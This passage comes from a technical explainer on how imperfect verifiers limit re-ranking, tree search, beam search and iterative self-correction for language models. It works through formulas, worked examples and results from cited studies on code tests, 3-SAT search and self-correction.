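More samples do not change this ratio. At *p* = 0.05, a batch of 100 answers contains at least one right answer 99% of the time, yet re-ranking with the 90% verifier still succeeds only 32% of the time. For a system that returns nothing when no answer passes, Iyengar derives a success rate of precision × (1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ), where *s* is the chance that an answer passes and *n* is the number of samples. The number of samples affects only the chance that something passes, so the success rate cannot exceed precision. In the example with *p* = 0.3, even unlimited sampling would raise re-ranking only from 70% to 79%, so giving it the computing time that tree search uses would help only up to that limit.

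The ceiling matters less with few samples. Iyengar also proves that false accepts lower the success rate by at most *n·f*. With five samples, a verifier that passes 1% of wrong answers lowers re-ranking's success rate by at most five percentage points, however hard the problem is.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) paired 12 generators with 12 verifiers and sampled until an answer passed, up to ten times. A score estimated from one round of verification reliably predicted how much each pair gained, and its predictions were more accurate when up to ten attempts were allowed than when the limit was three.

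### False rejects cost samples, and false accepts set the ceiling

A strict verifier that passes half of the right answers and no wrong ones has an average accuracy of 75% across the two kinds. At *p* = 0.3 with five samples, it gives re-ranking a 63% success rate, compared with 70% for the 90% verifier. With ten samples, the strict verifier leads by 84% to 78%. Its success rate keeps rising towards 100% as samples increase, because another attempt can make up for a false reject, while the 90% verifier's rate can never exceed 79%.

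Lowering either error rate helps, but false accepts usually matter more when right answers are rare. With 90% accuracy and five samples, as before, halving the false reject rate raises success from 70% to 72%, while halving the false accept rate raises it to 75%.

### Unit tests that pass wrong programs

Programming is a natural place to test this ceiling because developers often check code with unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. A program can pass every test and still be wrong on other inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measures how far such tests limit repeated sampling.

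They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They treated the original unit tests as the verifier and much larger test suites, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, as the truth. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+. One HumanEval task asks for the positive numbers in a list. A program by the model CodeGen-6B converted each number to an integer, so it would return 2 for 2.5. It passed the original tests, which contained only integers, but failed the larger suite.

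Such gaps were common, and the original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks. Weaker models also had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. If a weak model has an unlimited budget and samples until a program passes, its accuracy equals the share of its passing programs that are correct. If a stronger model is right more often than that on its first try, the weak model cannot catch up by sampling more. Several of the weaker models could not match GPT-4o for this reason.

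Stroebl and colleagues then asked how many attempts a system should make if a wrong program does harm. They scored a right program as +1, no program as 0 and a wrong program as a penalty. With a penalty of −4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a large enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

The advice to stop early holds only if returning a wrong program is worse than returning nothing. Otherwise, another attempt after a rejection can't lower the expected reward. Chen and colleagues scored wrong programs no worse than missing ones, so the finding that the best number of attempts is often below ten does not apply to their comparison.

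### Why later attempts are riskier

On a single problem, a passing answer is equally likely to be right on the first attempt and the fiftieth. Across many problems, later attempts are riskier because the easy problems have already produced a passing answer. Stroebl and colleagues modeled this with two kinds of task, using rates from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and the model solves them 87% of the time.
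- 42% of tasks are hard, and it solves them 13% of the time.
- The tests pass every right program and 25% of wrong ones.

The precision formula gives a passing program a 96% chance of being correct on an easy task but only 37% on a hard one. Hard tasks make up 83% of the tasks still open after one rejection and 97% after two. If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, a second attempt adds about 0.02 to the average reward per task and a third subtracts about 0.01, so the best limit is two attempts.

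Real models varied more than this. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong programs among those returned rose steeply with the number of attempts. For the Code Llama and Command families it rose slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when returning a wrong program did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues found no clear reason for the difference.

### What later studies of code found

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open what would happen with tests written by language models. Later results suggest that model-written tests have similar gaps. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025), human reviewers found that only 21% of model-written unit tests were both correct and complete. Another 53.6% were correct but incomplete, and incomplete tests let wrong programs pass.

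Using a larger model to write the tests may not help much. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) kept the same pool of up to 500 programs per task and replaced a 7-billion-parameter test-writing model with a 32-billion-parameter one. The accuracy of the selected programs changed by only 0.5 points on MBPP+ and 1.2 on HumanEval+. The tests evidently still failed to distinguish some wrong programs from right ones.

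The verifier can also share a misunderstanding with the generator. *Verification Trap* (2026) added a false statement to programming tasks that the input list was already sorted. Models then wrote fewer tests with unsorted lists, the inputs that would expose a program relying on that statement. Sampling more programs does not correct a mistake that comes from the prompt.

In *Test-Time Self-Play*, Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) controlled the false accept rate by building verifiers that rejected 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of wrong programs. They tested these on competition problems with Qwen3-8B, an open model, and also used the problems' own public and private tests. Drawing more samples helped mainly when the verifier was strong enough to reject wrong programs, as the formula implies. Even the 75% verifier passes a quarter of wrong programs, so at *p* = 0.3 its precision is only 63%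 if it passes every right one.

Iyengar's follow-up to Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass the tests, using 17 models on HumanEval+. The share was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication, but Stroebl and colleagues measured a different rate, the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, and found what looks like the opposite pattern.

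Both patterns can hold at once. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time, the strong one 90%, and all correct programs pass the tests. With Iyengar's false accept rates, precision is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. The strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests catch a smaller share of them. A verifier's accuracy therefore depends on the generator, and the same tests can be less accurate on a better generator's programs.

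When a verifier gives scores, adjusting the threshold may solve this problem, but a fixed set of unit tests has no threshold to adjust. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score answers from two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. At a fixed threshold, wrong answers from the larger model passed more often under 16 of the 19. The difference disappeared when Iyengar set the threshold separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed.

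### Choosing between the two kinds of error

Raising the threshold of a scoring verifier reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. The ROC curve shows this trade-off by plotting *t* against *f* for every threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that the success of re-ranking on a given question depends only on *p* and the shape of this curve.

The shape matters because two verifiers can have the same pairwise accuracy and very different ceilings. Take two illustrative verifiers:

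- The *even* verifier returns only pass or fail, and judges 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong answers correctly.
- The *selective* verifier scores 80% of right answers above every wrong answer, but can't tell the remaining 20% from wrong ones.

If a coin toss settles ties, each orders 90% of right–wrong pairs correctly. At *p* = 0.3, re-ranking succeeds at the following rates.

| Samples | Even verifier | Selective verifier |
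|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 47% | 47% |
| 5 | 70% | 77% |
| 20 | 79% | over 99% |
| Unlimited | 79% | 100% |

With two samples, pairwise accuracy *A* determines the result, which is *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*)·*A*. With many samples, the winner almost always comes from the top of the score range, so the result depends on how much more often right answers get top scores than wrong answers do. The slope of the ROC curve near *f* = 0 then replaces the ratio *t*/*f* in the precision formula.

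Results with a few samples are therefore a poor guide to results with many. When Dorner and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer school maths problems from GSM8K, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy at small sampling budgets, and a clear gap appeared only at larger ones. If some wrong answers reliably outscore right ones, accuracy can even fall as the number of samples grows, because a larger batch is more likely to contain one of those wrong answers.

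The reliability of top scores also varies by subject. Iyengar examined a score that combines the outputs of many weaker verifiers. On the competition problems in MATH-500, the top-scored answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a random answer accepted by language-model judges. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, the top-scored answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46% to 49% when using a single judge's verdict.

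A system can also use rejection sampling, which draws one answer at a time and stops at the first that passes. This takes 1/*s* samples on average. With the 90% verifier and *p* = 0.3, rejection sampling needs about 2.9 samples and succeeds 79% of the time, while re-ranking five samples succeeds 70% of the time. Dorner and colleagues proved that rejection sampling does at least as well as re-ranking for the same average number of samples, provided that the ROC curve is concave. The advantage vanishes at large budgets. Rejection sampling also uses an unpredictable number of samples and is hard to run in parallel.

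Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, express the verifier's contribution through Youden's index, *J* = *t* − *f*. With no limit on sampling, the precision formula can be rewritten as a gain over the generator:

precision − *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)·*J* / *s*

The gain is zero when a verifier passes right and wrong answers equally often, but *J* alone doesn't determine the gain. The even verifier (0.9 − 0.1) and the selective verifier with its threshold set just above every wrong answer (0.8 − 0) both have *J* = 0.8. The selective verifier reaches 100% precision by passing 24% of answers instead of 34%, so it needs about 4.2 samples per accepted answer instead of 2.9. In an experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, one verifier passed fewer answers than a perfect verifier would have. It would have needed about eight samples per accepted answer, compared with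 about six for the perfect verifier.

Mukherjee and colleagues' more general theory covers systems that can depart only a limited distance from the generator's usual answers. As this limit loosens, the best possible result improves, and a system with an imperfect verifier at first falls further behind it. The gap may then shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, but it eventually levels off at 1 minus the verifier's precision, which gives the same ceiling.

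Some tasks have degrees of quality instead of right and wrong answers. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) models quality and the verifier's score as two normally distributed quantities with correlation ρ. Re-ranking then gains exactly ρ times as much as it would with a perfect verifier. The gain has no ceiling in this model, but at ρ = 0.5, re-ranking needs about 60 samples to match what a perfect verifier achieves with five. This result depends on the assumption of normal distributions. In a synthetic test with flaws that re-ranking could exploit, a verifier with ρ of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect verifier's gain at 4,096 samples.

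### Dividing a budget between samples and checks

Since drawing more samples raises accuracy only up to a ceiling, it may be better to use part of the budget to check each answer several times. The odds formula implies that repeated checking raises the ceiling only if it increases *t*/*f*. A majority vote among judges doesn't always increase this ratio, because judges can make the same mistakes.

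Iyengar tested this with eight language-model judges on answers from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The system used either one check or the majority verdict of nine, with a randomly chosen judge for each check. On GPQA, using nine checks instead of one cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised the acceptance of right ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 points with four samples and by 4.8 points with 64.

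On MATH-500, nine checks increased the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of right answers by only 3%, and success barely changed. A third of the wrong answers had passed at least six of the eight judges, so a majority vote made accepting those answers more likely.

A verifier can do harm when the system has only one attempt. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, an agent fixed 32.5% with one attempt each. Discarding any fix that a verifier scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the system had no others to return. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, selected no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With two or more attempts, returning the top-scored fix did better than any threshold tested.

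SPLIT uses a small set of problems with known answers to decide how to divide the budget. It estimates how hard the problems are, how often the verifier errs and how much the errors coincide, then picks the division with the highest predicted success. Across the settings tested, a version of SPLIT came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. On the MATH problems, always using the strongest model lost about 12 points, largely because small budgets didn't cover even one of its answers.

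It also helps to stop sampling a problem once an answer passes, since a random choice among several passing answers would be no more likely to be right than the first. On CodeContests, a set of programming competition problems, this saved 5% to 25% of the budget. Using the saved budget on unsolved problems, and updating the choice of model after each rejection, raised the success rate by a further 0.56 points on average.

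SPLIT needs labeled problems that resemble those it will be used on, and new measurements whenever the generator changes. It was also less useful for predicting the standard form of re-ranking, which returns the top-scored answer. On SWE-Bench Verified, its forecasts for that method were off by an average of 3.3 points, compared with 1.6 for a simple curve fitted to the early results.

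## Why do verifier errors hurt tree search more?

Tree search uses the verifier's scores at every step, so verifier errors hurt it in three ways. Errors compound along a path, an early mistake commits the search to a bad branch, and picking the highest of many noisy scores favors candidates whose scores are too high.

### Errors multiply along a path

Suppose a problem takes five steps, and at each step the search chooses between two options. One is viable. The other is dead, meaning that no continuation can turn it into a right answer. The search follows the verifier's choice and never goes back. If each choice is right with probability *a*, independently of the others, the search succeeds with probability *a*⁵. Longer problems are less forgiving:

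| Right choices at each step | Success over 5 steps | Over 10 steps | Over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

In the five-step problem, one more point of accuracy raises the success rate by about 2 points when accuracy is 80%, 3.3 points when it is 90%, and 5 points when it is near 100%. In the re-ranking example, each point of accuracy added about one point of success at every level. This steepening resembles the sharp rise that Chen and colleagues saw in tree search at τ = 0.9.

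Tree search can still beat re-ranking even though its per-step accuracies multiply. If the generator chose at random at each of the five steps, only one complete answer in 32 would be right. An answer that passed a 90% accurate verifier would then be right 22.5% of the time, and re-ranking more samples would not improve on that. Tree search reaches 59% because the verifier checks every step instead of only the whole answer. It would lose this advantage if the verifier were less than about 74% accurate on single steps.

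The model is too pessimistic because it leaves out backtracking and multiple solutions. A search that can backtrack may recover from a wrong choice, and a search that rejects one correct path can still succeed if there are others. The model also assumes that errors at different steps are independent. If a verifier judged every step correctly on 90% of problems and every step wrongly on the rest, the search would succeed 90% of the time instead of 59%.

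### Pruning viable branches

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, measured how much verifier errors hurt a search that backtracks. They used 3-SAT logic puzzles, in which the solver must set each variable to true or false so that every condition holds. Each condition states a value for three variables and holds if at least one of them has its stated value. The puzzles had 50 variables and about 200 conditions, and all were solvable.

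The search sets one variable at a time, and a program works out which other values follow. When a condition can no longer hold, the search backtracks and tries something else. A partial solution can become impossible to complete long before such a contradiction appears, so detecting this early saves a lot of work. With no detector, the search solved 50.8% of the puzzles and backtracked about 518 times per solved puzzle. With a perfect detector, which used an exact solver to check whether any solution remained, it solved all of them and backtracked about twice per puzzle.

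Phua and colleagues then made the perfect detector err at a chosen rate. One set of runs tested false rejects, where the detector pruned viable states, and the other tested false accepts, where it let dead states through. Some of the figures come from a single run.

| Error rate | Puzzles solved with false rejects | Puzzles solved with false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 100% |
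| 10% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 15% | 70.5% | 100% |
| 20% | 55.9% | 100% |
| 30% | 17.4% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 100% |

A detector that wrongly pruned 20% of viable states was hardly better than no detector, and one that wrongly pruned 30% was much worse. Missing half of the dead states did no harm, because the search eventually ran into a contradiction and backtracked. But missing all of them, which is equivalent to having no detector, halved the solve rate.

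In the puzzles, a false accept wastes time, but a false reject can remove the solution for good. False accepts are the more harmful error in re-ranking because they cap accuracy, whereas a false reject only means drawing another sample. The difference arises partly because the puzzle's own conditions determine whether a finished solution is right, so the search can never return a wrong one. A language model writing an essay or a proof in plain English has no such check and may never meet a contradiction that forces it to turn back, so false accepts are harmful there too.

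#### How many false rejects can a search tolerate?

Consider one path to a solution, along which the search consults the detector at *M* viable states. If the detector wrongly prunes each with probability α, the path survives the first check with probability 1 − α, the first two with probability (1 − α)², and all of them with probability

P(path survives) = (1 − α)ᴹ

To keep the path with probability *q*, set this equal to *q* and solve for α:

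α = 1 − *q*^(1/*M*) ≈ ln(1/*q*) / *M*

The tolerable error rate is therefore roughly inversely proportional to the number of checks. With 20 checks, a path has a 50% chance of surviving if the false reject rate is 3.4%, and a 90% chance if it is 0.5%. With 100 checks, the false reject rate must be 0.7% for a 50% chance and 0.1% for a 90% chance.

These rates are averages, and a path is less likely to survive when errors are spread unevenly across checks. If each of five checks has a 10% error rate, the path survives 59% of the time. If one check is wrong half the time and the other four are perfect, the average error rate is still 10%, but the path survives only 50% of the time.

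At a false reject rate of 10%, a path with 20 checks should survive only 12% of the time, yet the search solved 88.6% of the puzzles. The formula follows a single path, and a puzzle can have several solutions and several routes to each. If there are *R* independent routes, the search fails only when the detector cuts all of them:

P(solved) = 1 − (1 − (1 − α)ᴹ)ᴿ

Phua and colleagues fitted this formula to their results, and it accounted for 99.6% of the variation. They treated *M* and *R* as effective numbers because real routes overlap. For example, four routes with eight checks each would give solve rates of 89%, 52% and 21% at false reject rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, close to what they measured. Extra routes let the search tolerate more errors, but each route's chance of surviving still falls exponentially with its length.

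A learned detector has to stay below this limit while still pruning often enough to be useful. Phua and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognize dead states before a contradiction appeared, but neither met both requirements. The classifiers never pruned anything at their default thresholds, and at thresholds where they pruned often, they also removed viable branches, which lowered the solve rate.

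### An early mistake affects every later candidate

Re-ranking samples its answers independently, so a bad opening in one doesn't affect the others. If the generator writes a viable opening half of the time, five samples will all start badly only 3% of the time. A tree search that uses a 90% accurate verifier to choose between one viable opening and one bad one will pick the bad one 10% of the time, and everything it writes from there is wrong. If it then samples five candidates at each of the next four steps, all 20 will be wrong, and ranking them correctly can't fix the answer.

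In a search that never backtracks, accuracy at later steps can't make up for early errors. If a verifier is right 70% of the time at the first step and always right afterwards, the search succeeds at most 70% of the time. Trained verifiers tend to be least reliable at these early steps, when the final answer is still far away.

Chen and colleagues' tree search could return to an opening it had passed over only if the current branch's scores fell below those of the alternatives. Random errors tend to get corrected this way, because the verifier's next score for the branch will probably be right. Persistent errors tend not to, because a verifier that scores the singer query too highly with the extra column of names will probably still do so once the query has FROM and WHERE clauses.

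Chen and colleagues' simulated verifier drew a fresh random error for each score, so later scores could correct earlier mistakes. That may be one reason tree search did worse with GPT-3.5-Turbo as the verifier than expected from the simulation, even though the model ordered about 90% of the SQL pairs correctly.

### The highest score is often a lucky one

A verifier that orders 90% of right–wrong pairs correctly will choose the right candidate 90% of the time when there is one right candidate and one wrong one. With more wrong candidates, it chooses the right one less often, because there are more chances that a wrong one gets an unusually high score.

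To see how quickly this matters, suppose the verifier's score is a candidate's true value plus normally distributed noise. All dead candidates have the same true value, and the single viable one has a higher value, set so that it beats any one dead candidate 90% of the time. It then gets the top score at the following rates:

| Dead candidates | Viable candidate ranks first |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
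| 4 | 74% |
| 9 | 61% |
| 19 | 49% |
| 99 | 26% |

Re-ranking has this problem too, but it selects only once. If a search must pick the one viable candidate out of five at each of five steps, and does so with probability 0.74 each time, it succeeds with probability 0.74⁵, or 22%.

A strong generator greatly reduces the risk. With the same verifier, a viable candidate ranks first 61% of the time when one of ten candidates is viable, and 97% of the time when five are. With more viable candidates, it is more likely that at least one scores well, and there are fewer dead ones that could outscore it by chance.

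In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) turn this effect into a theorem about search guided by a process reward model. Their model adds a bounded bias to the noise, so it also allows for some systematic error. With *V* viable and *D* dead candidates, the chance that a dead one ranks first is at least

Φ(λ/σ)ⱽ × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)ᴰ]

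Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. Γ is the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead one before noise is added. The bound uses a cutoff score that depends on λ. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that every viable candidate scores below the cutoff, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that at least one dead candidate scores above it. When both happen, the search must choose a dead candidate.

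The bound holds for any λ, so we can choose the one that gives the highest lower bound. In the example above, with one viable and nine dead candidates, this guarantees a failure rate of at least 18%. The true rate is 39%, more than twice the bound.

Joo and Klabjan also show why sampling more continuations may not help. If each continuation has a 10% chance of being viable, a batch of five contains no viable one 59% of the time, and a batch of 20 only 12% of the time. But the larger batch also contains about 18 nonviable candidates, and the verifier might score any of them above the viable ones. Whether a larger batch helps the search depends on which effect is larger. The search faces this risk at every step, and if it keeps only the top candidate, it can't recover from a wrong choice.

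In Chen and colleagues' tree search, this bias also affected each branch's score, because a branch received the best score among its completions. At τ = 0.9, the verifier misjudged a single completion 10% of the time, so it had a 41% chance of misjudging an opening whose five completions were all wrong. Iterative correction had the same chance of stopping immediately when all five of its candidates were wrong.

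### What a wider beam changes

In a beam search that keeps *w* partial answers at each step, a viable candidate survives unless at least *w* dead ones outrank it. With one viable and nine dead candidates in the example above, a beam of three keeps the viable one 87% of the time, and a beam of one keeps it 61% of the time. After five such steps, the chance of still having a viable answer is 51% with a beam of three and 9% with a beam of one. With the wider beam, the verifier must then pick the right answer from the three finished ones. Joo and Klabjan derive a corresponding bound and conclude that a wider beam reduces the problem but does not remove it.

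My example's independent noise is generous to wide beams, because partial answers that look alike tend to share the same error.

If the verifier overrates one opening, continuations of that opening can fill the beam, and a beam of three then protects against the error little better than a beam of one.

Joo and Klabjan's remedy, maximin search, chooses partial answers that score well and differ from each other. It adds up the scores of a set of candidates and subtracts a penalty that is larger when the candidates are more similar. On MATH-500, with the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and 16 parallel attempts, ordinary guided beam search solved 72.4% of the problems, re-ranking 75.2% and maximin search 76.8%. All three used the same verifier, so beam search fell behind re-ranking at least partly because of how it used the scores.

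Joo and Klabjan report an average relative improvement of 17% to 35% over ordinary guided search. Much of it comes from two sets of 30 competition problems on which scores were low, so a rise from 4.4% to 8.9% counts as a doubling. On MATH-500, the gains were 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. In a separate test on 100 problems, they added random noise to the verifier's scores. At a noise level of 1.0, ordinary guided search lost 12.7% of its accuracy and maximin search lost 1.4%.

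Widening the beam can even make results worse. In *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) derive a maximum useful beam width that depends on the verifier's signal-to-noise ratio, which is the size of the real differences between candidates relative to the random errors in their scores. They tested the theory with three 7-billion-parameter models on 5,975 reasoning questions. When the search ranked candidates by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the text, the best width was one, so search brought no benefit. When a process reward model scored the candidates instead, the best width was the largest tested.

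*Automated Proving of Shannon-Type Entropy Inequalities via Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gives a small example from mathematics. The search proved 16 of 30 hard inequalities with a beam of 32, but only 10 with a beam of 64 and otherwise identical settings. The failed runs at the wider setting had not run out of time or space, and the researchers attribute the failures to distracting branches that led the search away from valid proofs. The gap may be exaggerated, because they picked the beam of 32 as the best of many settings on the same 30 problems, and picking the highest of many noisy results favors lucky settings just as it favors lucky candidates.

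Another way to reduce the bias is to sometimes accept lower-scoring steps. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* proposes one step at a time and accepts it with a probability that depends on its score. In the simplest setting, a viable step with a combined score of 0.8 has an 80% chance of acceptance when the generator proposes it, and an overrated dead step with a score of 0.9 has a 90% chance. Beam search that keeps only one step would always take the dead step when choosing between them. After five rejections, the method picks one of the five proposals at random, favoring those with higher scores. It then takes a majority vote among independent attempts, so one bad choice affects only one vote.

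### Backtracking with an imperfect verifier

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how a search can limit the damage from verifier errors by going back to earlier steps. The verifier estimates the value of a partial answer, which for right-or-wrong tasks is the chance that the generator would complete it correctly. A simple method picks each next step with probability proportional to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value of the partial answer with that step added. With perfect estimates, this method produces only right answers, in the same proportions as the generator would, but small errors can move it far from those proportions.

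In one of their examples, the generator writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and a string is right if it contains no *c*. Suppose the verifier overrates every partial string that ends in *a* by 10%. The method then picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, the two extra *a*'s are hard to notice because the count normally varies by about five. In a string of 10,000 letters, there are about 238 extra *a*'s, while the normal variation is about 50. Every string is still right, so the error changes how often each right answer appears but doesn't affect accuracy.

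In another example, the verifier's estimate lags one step behind. It shows whether the previous step was good but gives no information about the step the search is choosing, so the search can use it only by backtracking.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, can. It wanders through the tree of partial answers, and at each turn it does one of three things:

- It stays where it is, with probability one half.
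- It moves forward to a next step, with a weight equal to the generator's probability for that step times the estimated value of the new partial answer.
- It goes back one step, with a weight equal to the estimated value of the current partial answer.

Suppose a partial answer has a true value of 0.2, but the verifier scores it 0.4. This error doubles the weight of moving there. Once the algorithm is there, the weight for going back is 0.4. If the verifier scores the continuations correctly, the total weight for moving forward is only 0.2, so two thirds of the algorithm's moves from there are backward, compared with half if the score were correct. The error makes the algorithm enter the branch more often but also back out of it more often, and over a long walk these effects cancel. How often the walk visits a particular complete answer then depends only on the generator's probability for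 that answer and its final score.

This cancellation takes time. The number of moves needed to complete an answer of *H* steps grows roughly with *H*³, or with *H*² after a modification. Doubling the length of an answer therefore makes the search at least four times as long.

The guarantee also requires an exact check of complete answers, and every estimate along the way must be within a fixed factor of the true value. A verifier that gives a viable partial answer a value of zero violates the second condition. As with the false rejects in the logic puzzles, the algorithm would never enter that branch, so it could not discover the mistake. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for verifiers whose errors are small only on average and for tasks without an exact final check. In that case, most of the answers that an ideal sampler would produce still have a reasonable chance of appearing,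 but the bound on the number of moves grows with *H*⁵.

Their experiments were small and mostly measured how closely the outputs matched the ideal proportions. In one synthetic task, where the verifier could judge some positions much better than others, VGB found a correct answer faster than the forward-only method, and its advantage grew with the length of the answer. In another experiment, the language model Qwen-2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function. Compared with the forward-only method, VGB came closer to the ideal mix of test lengths and did about as well on the types of data and the number of distinct tests. These gains generally required more computation.

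## Why does iterative correction need verdicts that are almost always right?

Iterative correction revises complete answers, so it can't get stuck extending a bad opening as tree search can. But each revision replaces the previous answer, so the method may lose a correct answer that the verifier wrongly rejects.

### Right and wrong as two states

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, model correction as movement between two states. Before each round, the current answer is either right or wrong, and two rates determine what happens next:

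- *k* is the chance that a right answer is still right after the round.
- *r* is the chance that a wrong answer becomes right.

If a share *A* of the answers is right before a round, the share afterwards is

*A*·*k* + (1 − *A*)·*r*

Accuracy stops changing when the loop breaks as many answers as it repairs, so that *A*(1 − *k*) = (1 − *A*)*r*. Solving for *A* gives

settled accuracy = *r* / (1 − *k* + *r*)

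The starting accuracy doesn't appear in this formula, so the same loop raises accuracy that starts below the settled level and lowers accuracy that starts above it. Each round multiplies the gap between the current accuracy and the settled level by *k* − *r*.

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, repeating each question for five rounds. They estimated *k* and *r* from a single round, and the predicted curves closely matched the measured ones. When they artificially changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy stayed the same.

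To see where the verifier comes in, suppose the loop revises only the answers that the verifier flags as wrong. The generator repairs 10% of the flagged wrong answers, and 60% of the flagged right answers survive revision. If the verifier judges a share *a* of both right and wrong answers correctly, then

*k* = *a* + 0.6(1 − *a*)

*r* = 0.1*a*

At *a* = 0.8, *k* is 0.92 and *r* is 0.08, so accuracy settles at 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.08), or 50%.

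| Verifier accuracy | Right answers broken per round | Wrong answers repaired per round | Settled accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12% | 7% | 37% |
| 80% | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| 90% | 4% | 9% | 69% |
| 95% | 2% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 9.9% | 96% |
| 100% | 0% | 10% | 100% |

The last ten points of verifier accuracy add 31 points to the accuracy that iterative correction settles at. The gain comes mostly from the generator no longer changing right answers to wrong ones, since it repairs wrong answers about as often as before.

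The loop approaches these levels slowly. With a 90% accurate verifier, it covers about half the distance in five rounds, so a generator that starts at 50% rises to 60%, and one that starts at 90% falls to 80%.

The formula also gives the verifier accuracy at which the loop merely preserves the accuracy of the first answers. With the same revision rates, the results are:

| Accuracy of first answers | Verifier accuracy needed to break even |
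|---|---|
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 98.7% |

Better generators need better verifiers because they have more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to repair. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states that correction improves accuracy only if the repair rate (the share of wrong answers fixed) exceeds the breakage rate (the share of right answers broken) multiplied by *A*/(1 − *A*), where *A* is the share of first answers that are right. The multiplier is 3 when 75% of first answers are right and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, even a generator that repaired every wrong answer would become less accurate if it broke more than one in 19 right answers.

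The model treats all questions alike, so its long-run figures are optimistic. A perfect verifier leads to 100% accuracy only if the generator can eventually fix every wrong answer. In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, correction with an error-free oracle reached only 76% on Spider before the stopping rules ended the loop.

### Overwriting right answers and stopping on wrong ones

The two-state calculation assumes that the verifier keeps rechecking every answer, even one that has passed. Many loops stop at the first pass instead. This protects right answers but also returns wrong ones that pass by mistake. With the same revision rates and no limit on rounds, the chance of ending with a right answer is:

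| Verifier accuracy | If the first answer was right | If the first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 93% | 27% |
| 90% | 98% | 46% |
| 95% | 99% | 65% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | 91% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At 90% accuracy, the loop rarely overwrites a right answer, because the verifier must first reject it and the generator must then break it. Stopping on a wrong answer is now the bigger problem. In each round, a wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing and a 9% chance of repair, so the loop is slightly more likely to return it than to fix it. If the generator needs several attempts to repair an answer, the verifier has several chances to wrongly accept one.

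A stricter threshold reduces this risk but leads to more overwriting, which is what happened to correct SQL queries in Chen and colleagues' loop.

Rejection sampling avoids overwriting because it draws a fresh answer after each rejection. With the 90% verifier, rejection sampling succeeds 79% of the time on problems that the generator solves 30% of the time, compared with 62% for the loop. On problems that the generator solves only 5% of the time, the loop succeeds more often, 49% compared with 32%, because revision repairs 10% of wrong answers while a fresh attempt succeeds only 5% of the time. Correction can therefore beat sampling with an imperfect verifier, but only if the generator is more likely to repair a wrong answer than to solve the problem from scratch.

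### Early tests with and without correct labels

In 2023, several papers reported that language models could improve their reasoning by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed that some of these gains depended on using the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and then answered again, for up to two rounds. The questions came from GSM8K, the multiple-choice set CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-3.5 answered the full sets, and GPT-4 answered samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA. In one version, the loop stopped as soon as an answer matched the correct label. In the other, the model decided for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

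| Model | Questions | First answer | With correct labels | One round without labels | Two rounds without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
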